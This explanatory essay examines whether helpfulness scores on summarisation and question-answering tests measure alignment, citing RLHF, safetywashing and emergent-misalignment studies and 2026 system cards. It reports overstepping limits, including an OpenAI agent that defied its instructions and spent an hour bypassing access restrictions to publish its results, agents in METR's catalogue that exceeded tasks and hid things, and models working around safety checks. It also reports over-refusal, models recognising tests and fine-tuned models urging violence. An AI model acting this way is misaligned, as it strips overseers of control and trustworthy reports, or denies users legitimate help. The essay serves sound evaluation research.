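Doing what people want is a large part of alignment on most definitions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as how well an AI system follows its operators' goals, without misreading them or causing unintended consequences. It also sets out a common argument that alignment differs from capability, in which capability is what a model can do and "aimability" is how readily people can direct it. A helpful summary needs both, because the model must be able to write a summary and must write the one the person wanted.

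Stiennon and colleagues also treated summarisation as practice for harder problems. A training method that can teach a model what people mean by a good summary may also work on tasks where mistakes do more damage. On this view, the scores are evidence mainly about the method and secondarily about the particular model.

Bai and colleagues found that the two kinds of training can be combined, at least in reward models. They trained one set of reward models on comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, another on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, and a third on a mixture of the two. The large models trained on the mixture did as well on each kind of comparison as the models trained on that kind alone. But they did not train an assistant on the mixture and check its summaries.

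They did train assistants in a similar test with computer code, starting from models already fine-tuned on Python and applying RLHF using conversations that contained almost no code. This made the larger models better at programming, although prompting the original code model with a few examples worked slightly better.

Like the "alignment bonus" described earlier, these results show that alignment training need not damage a skill. But a helpfulness score would be good evidence of alignment only if models with the skill were usually aligned.

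### Helpful to everyone

Bai and colleagues' data shows how a model can be helpful without being harmless. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and chose the better of two responses at each turn. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of this data, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, with about 42,000 comparisons in each mixture.

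A reward model trained only on helpfulness did significantly worse than chance at picking the less harmful response. If helpfulness and harmlessness were unrelated, it would have been right about half the time. Instead, it tended to prefer the more harmful response, probably because assisting with a harmful request looks more helpful than refusing. Reward models trained only on harmlessness also did significantly worse than chance at picking the more helpful response.

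Training on both kinds of data largely solved this problem for reward models, especially large ones. Bai and colleagues also varied the weight $\lambda$ given to harmlessness in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising $\lambda$, the weight given to the harmlessness loss in training, from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. This may be because larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, and can therefore apply a different standard to each.

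The same difference appeared in the finished assistants. Red-teamers could get harmful responses far more easily from an assistant trained only to be helpful than from one trained on both kinds of data, which was still very helpful. The two barely differed on ordinary requests. When Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose ideal replies, crowdworkers preferred the replies of the assistant trained on both to the writers' replies 56% of the time, and those of the helpful-only assistant 51% of the time. The researchers caution that many of the writers' prompts were easy. Most tests of summaries and answers use similar inputs, so a developer relying on them would have judged both assistants good and missed the difference in harm.

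Developers still use helpful-only models, but only for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version, with no safeguards, on running online influence campaigns. It scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. In such a test, the helpful-only model represents what a malicious user could get from the model if it had no safeguards.

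### How much of the score is capability

A high helpfulness score may also show mainly that a model is capable. To measure how far this is true, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. With those weights written as $PC_1$, the capability score of model $i$ is:

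$$C_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the benchmarks. The researchers then calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, between the models' results on each safety or alignment test and their capability scores and, separately, the amount of computation used in training. On all the tests, a higher score is better.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
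|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A judge model's ratings of answers in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People's votes between two models' responses | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues treat as the standard tests of alignment with human preferences, therefore tracked general capability about as closely as an ordinary capability benchmark. Some of the best base models, which had no chat training, scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

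The result for sycophancy is more worrying, because more capable models did worse. This also limits how MT-Bench and sycophancy can be related. Spearman's correlation is an ordinary correlation between ranks, so for MT-Bench ($M$), capability ($C$) and resistance to sycophancy ($S$), measured on the same models:

$$r_{MS} \le r_{MC}\, r_{CS} + \sqrt{(1 - r_{MC}^2)(1 - r_{CS}^2)}$$

With the values in the table, the right-hand side is −0.53 + 0.46 = −0.07, so a higher MT-Bench score must have gone with at least slightly more sycophancy among these models.

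The study's models all date from 2024 or earlier. There are 26 of them, so a correlation of 62% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 80%. They also range from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and differences in capability that large can obscure all other differences. The finding therefore applies better to leaderboards of unrelated models than to comparisons between two versions of one model, such as an SFT model and the RLHF model built from it, which should have similar general capability. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction about the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It can be useful for comparing methods on a single model, but across models it mostly tracks accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%.

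*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* covers thousands of open models. Among those with at least 70 billion parameters, average scores on five capability benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.15 with a reward model's ranking for helpfulness and 0.20 with the matching ranking for honesty. Including models down to 30 billion parameters raised these correlations to 0.33 and 0.37. Capability probably predicts helpfulness rankings well only when the models differ greatly in size.

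The capability benchmarks still contained much of the relevant information. The correlations for the largest models rose to about 0.71 after the researchers gave more weight to the questions that best predicted preferences in other models. The weaker correlations before reweighting don't show that helpfulness scores measure alignment, because reward models' scores also depend on features such as length and style.

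### The same skills with worse behaviour

If capability explains much of a helpfulness score, the score may miss changes in behaviour that leave capability intact. Fine-tuning can produce such changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful responses to requests unrelated to programming, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

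Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets meant to cause this effect, including wrong answers to mathematics questions and bad financial advice. They tested the results with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out any item on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, the shift is:

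$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A model that goes from misbehaving 20% of the time to 60% has a shift of 0.5, because its rate has moved halfway from 20% to 100%. The researchers also measured capability as the average score on science questions, school mathematics and a test of following instructions. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift in misbehaviour | Change in capability, points | Change in share of coherent responses, points |
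|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-12B and the two older Qwen models misbehaved much more after fine-tuning, while their capability scores moved by less than two points. A developer who checked only those scores would have seen almost no sign of the misbehaviour. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts with good responses, which they could do for 12 of the datasets, misbehaviour hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the problem.

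This is less direct evidence about helpfulness scores, because the researchers did not ask anyone to rate the models' summaries or everyday answers. The same four models' responses to the test items were coherent less often, by 11 to 27 points, so raters might have noticed that something was wrong.

The effect also varies widely. The two newest models barely changed, though for Qwen3.8-27B this may be because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Across the eight models, the insecure-code dataset produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used, but it raised discrimination on the broader test by 0.18. The results come from one training run per model-dataset pair, and language models judged the responses.

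Ordinary training data can shift behaviour too. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on tasks that were not necessarily harmful became riskier on average in many categories, and safer in some, such as copyright. A developer who fine-tunes a model to write better summaries can't assume the rest of its behaviour is unchanged.

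### Misbehaviour that these tests have no room for

A summarisation or question-answering test usually gives the model a text or a question and asks for a short response. The model has no tools, no long task and no restrictions to work around. Some of the most serious misbehaviour can't happen under these conditions, even if the model would do it elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's own use of a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had the model attempt a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The challenge's rules ask entrants to submit results to a public code repository, and the model followed those instead. When it met restrictions meant to block outside access, where earlier models had given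 up, it spent about an hour finding a way past them and then published its work.

Measured by task outcome, the model's work was very helpful. It had found a significant improvement to the training method, and a series of later record-setting entries cited it. The conflicting instructions may explain why the model tried to publish, but they don't excuse bypassing the restrictions. OpenAI points out that the persistence that makes such a model useful on long tasks also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

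OpenAI's tests before this internal use had not captured the behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because each step can seem acceptable on its own.

Other developers' agents have done similar things. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. The catalogue contains only incidents that came to light, so it can't show how common such incidents are.

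They may be very rare and still matter. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found cases of the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a behaviour occurs at rate $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent trials is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs in exactly 0.01% of uses, a test with 1,000 inputs would have a 9.5% chance of catching it, even if the test could trigger it. A million uses would produce about 100 cases.

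### What laboratories measure in late 2026

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release. Anthropic's card from September 2026 has separate sections for alignment and capabilities, and it covers different aspects of helpfulness under different headings.

| What Anthropic tested | Section of the card |
|---|---|
| Quality of work on office, legal, health and long-document tasks | Capabilities |
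| Refusal of harmless requests | Safeguards and harmlessness |
| Inappropriate lack of cooperation | Alignment |
| Cooperation with misuse, and misleading users | Alignment |
| Invented facts, and honesty under pressure | Alignment |

How well the model does a job counts as capability, while failing to cooperate when it should counts as an alignment problem. HealthBench, the rubric-based test of health advice, is in the card's capabilities section, and none of the card's headings mentions summarisation.

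Alignment evaluations do include question answering, but as a test of honesty. On factual questions it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. A test that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement.

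The card also shows that one model can be more capable than another but less aligned. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on most capability tests and far better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests. In an automated audit of its behaviour, it was better aligned than Mythos 5 but slightly less aligned than Opus 5. Some of its faults were, in a sense, failures of too much helpfulness. It assisted with misuse and accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, both somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic also says that when the model worked around safety checks, it was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

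OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar division. Its alignment tests mostly check whether the model stays within security boundaries and its permissions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added in a later update that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested.

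The section of that card on responding safely also has a chart that plots how often each model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both.

Therefore, neither company treats a general helpfulness score as its measure of alignment. These accounts come from the models' developers, so they are better evidence of what the companies think is worth measuring than of how well aligned the models are.

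### Why helpfulness still belongs beside safety

A model that refuses reasonable requests is also misaligned, since it fails to do what people legitimately want. Bai and colleagues produced such models early in their project. Many gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

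Refusing is much easier for a model to learn than helping, because the model needs only to recognise sensitive requests and give a reply such as "I can't answer that" to score highly for harmlessness. The training data made this worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, which taught the models what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request would be. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

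A safety score reported alone can hide a model's failure to help with legitimate requests. A model that refuses everything handles 100% of harmful requests safely but helps with none of the legitimate ones, and a model that complies with everything does the reverse. Both models average 50% across the two scores, so readers need to see each score separately. Domingues and colleagues face the same problem with behaviours such as giving dangerous advice, where their scoring treats a refusal as the right outcome. They report refusal rates separately so that readers can tell whether a model has become safer or just less willing to answer.

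This argument gives more weight to low helpfulness scores than to high ones. By Bayes' rule, a high score changes the odds that a model is aligned as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{high})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{high})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{high} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{high} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

Suppose 95% of aligned models and 80% of misaligned ones would score highly on helpfulness, because most capable models write good summaries. If a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned before the test, a high score raises the probability that it is aligned only to 54%. A low score, which 5% of aligned models and 20% of misaligned ones would get, lowers it to 20%. These figures are invented, but a low score is stronger evidence than a high one whenever nearly all models do well on a test and aligned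 models fail less often.

The choice of requests also affects whether a helpfulness score detects needless refusals. These mostly happen when a harmless request, such as a question about medication doses or a request to summarise an article about a terrorist attack, resembles a harmful one. A cautious model is unlikely to refuse to summarise a typical Reddit post or news story, so it could score well on the standard datasets and still turn away many people with legitimate questions. To detect this, a helpfulness test needs legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, like those in the comparisons that both companies now publish.
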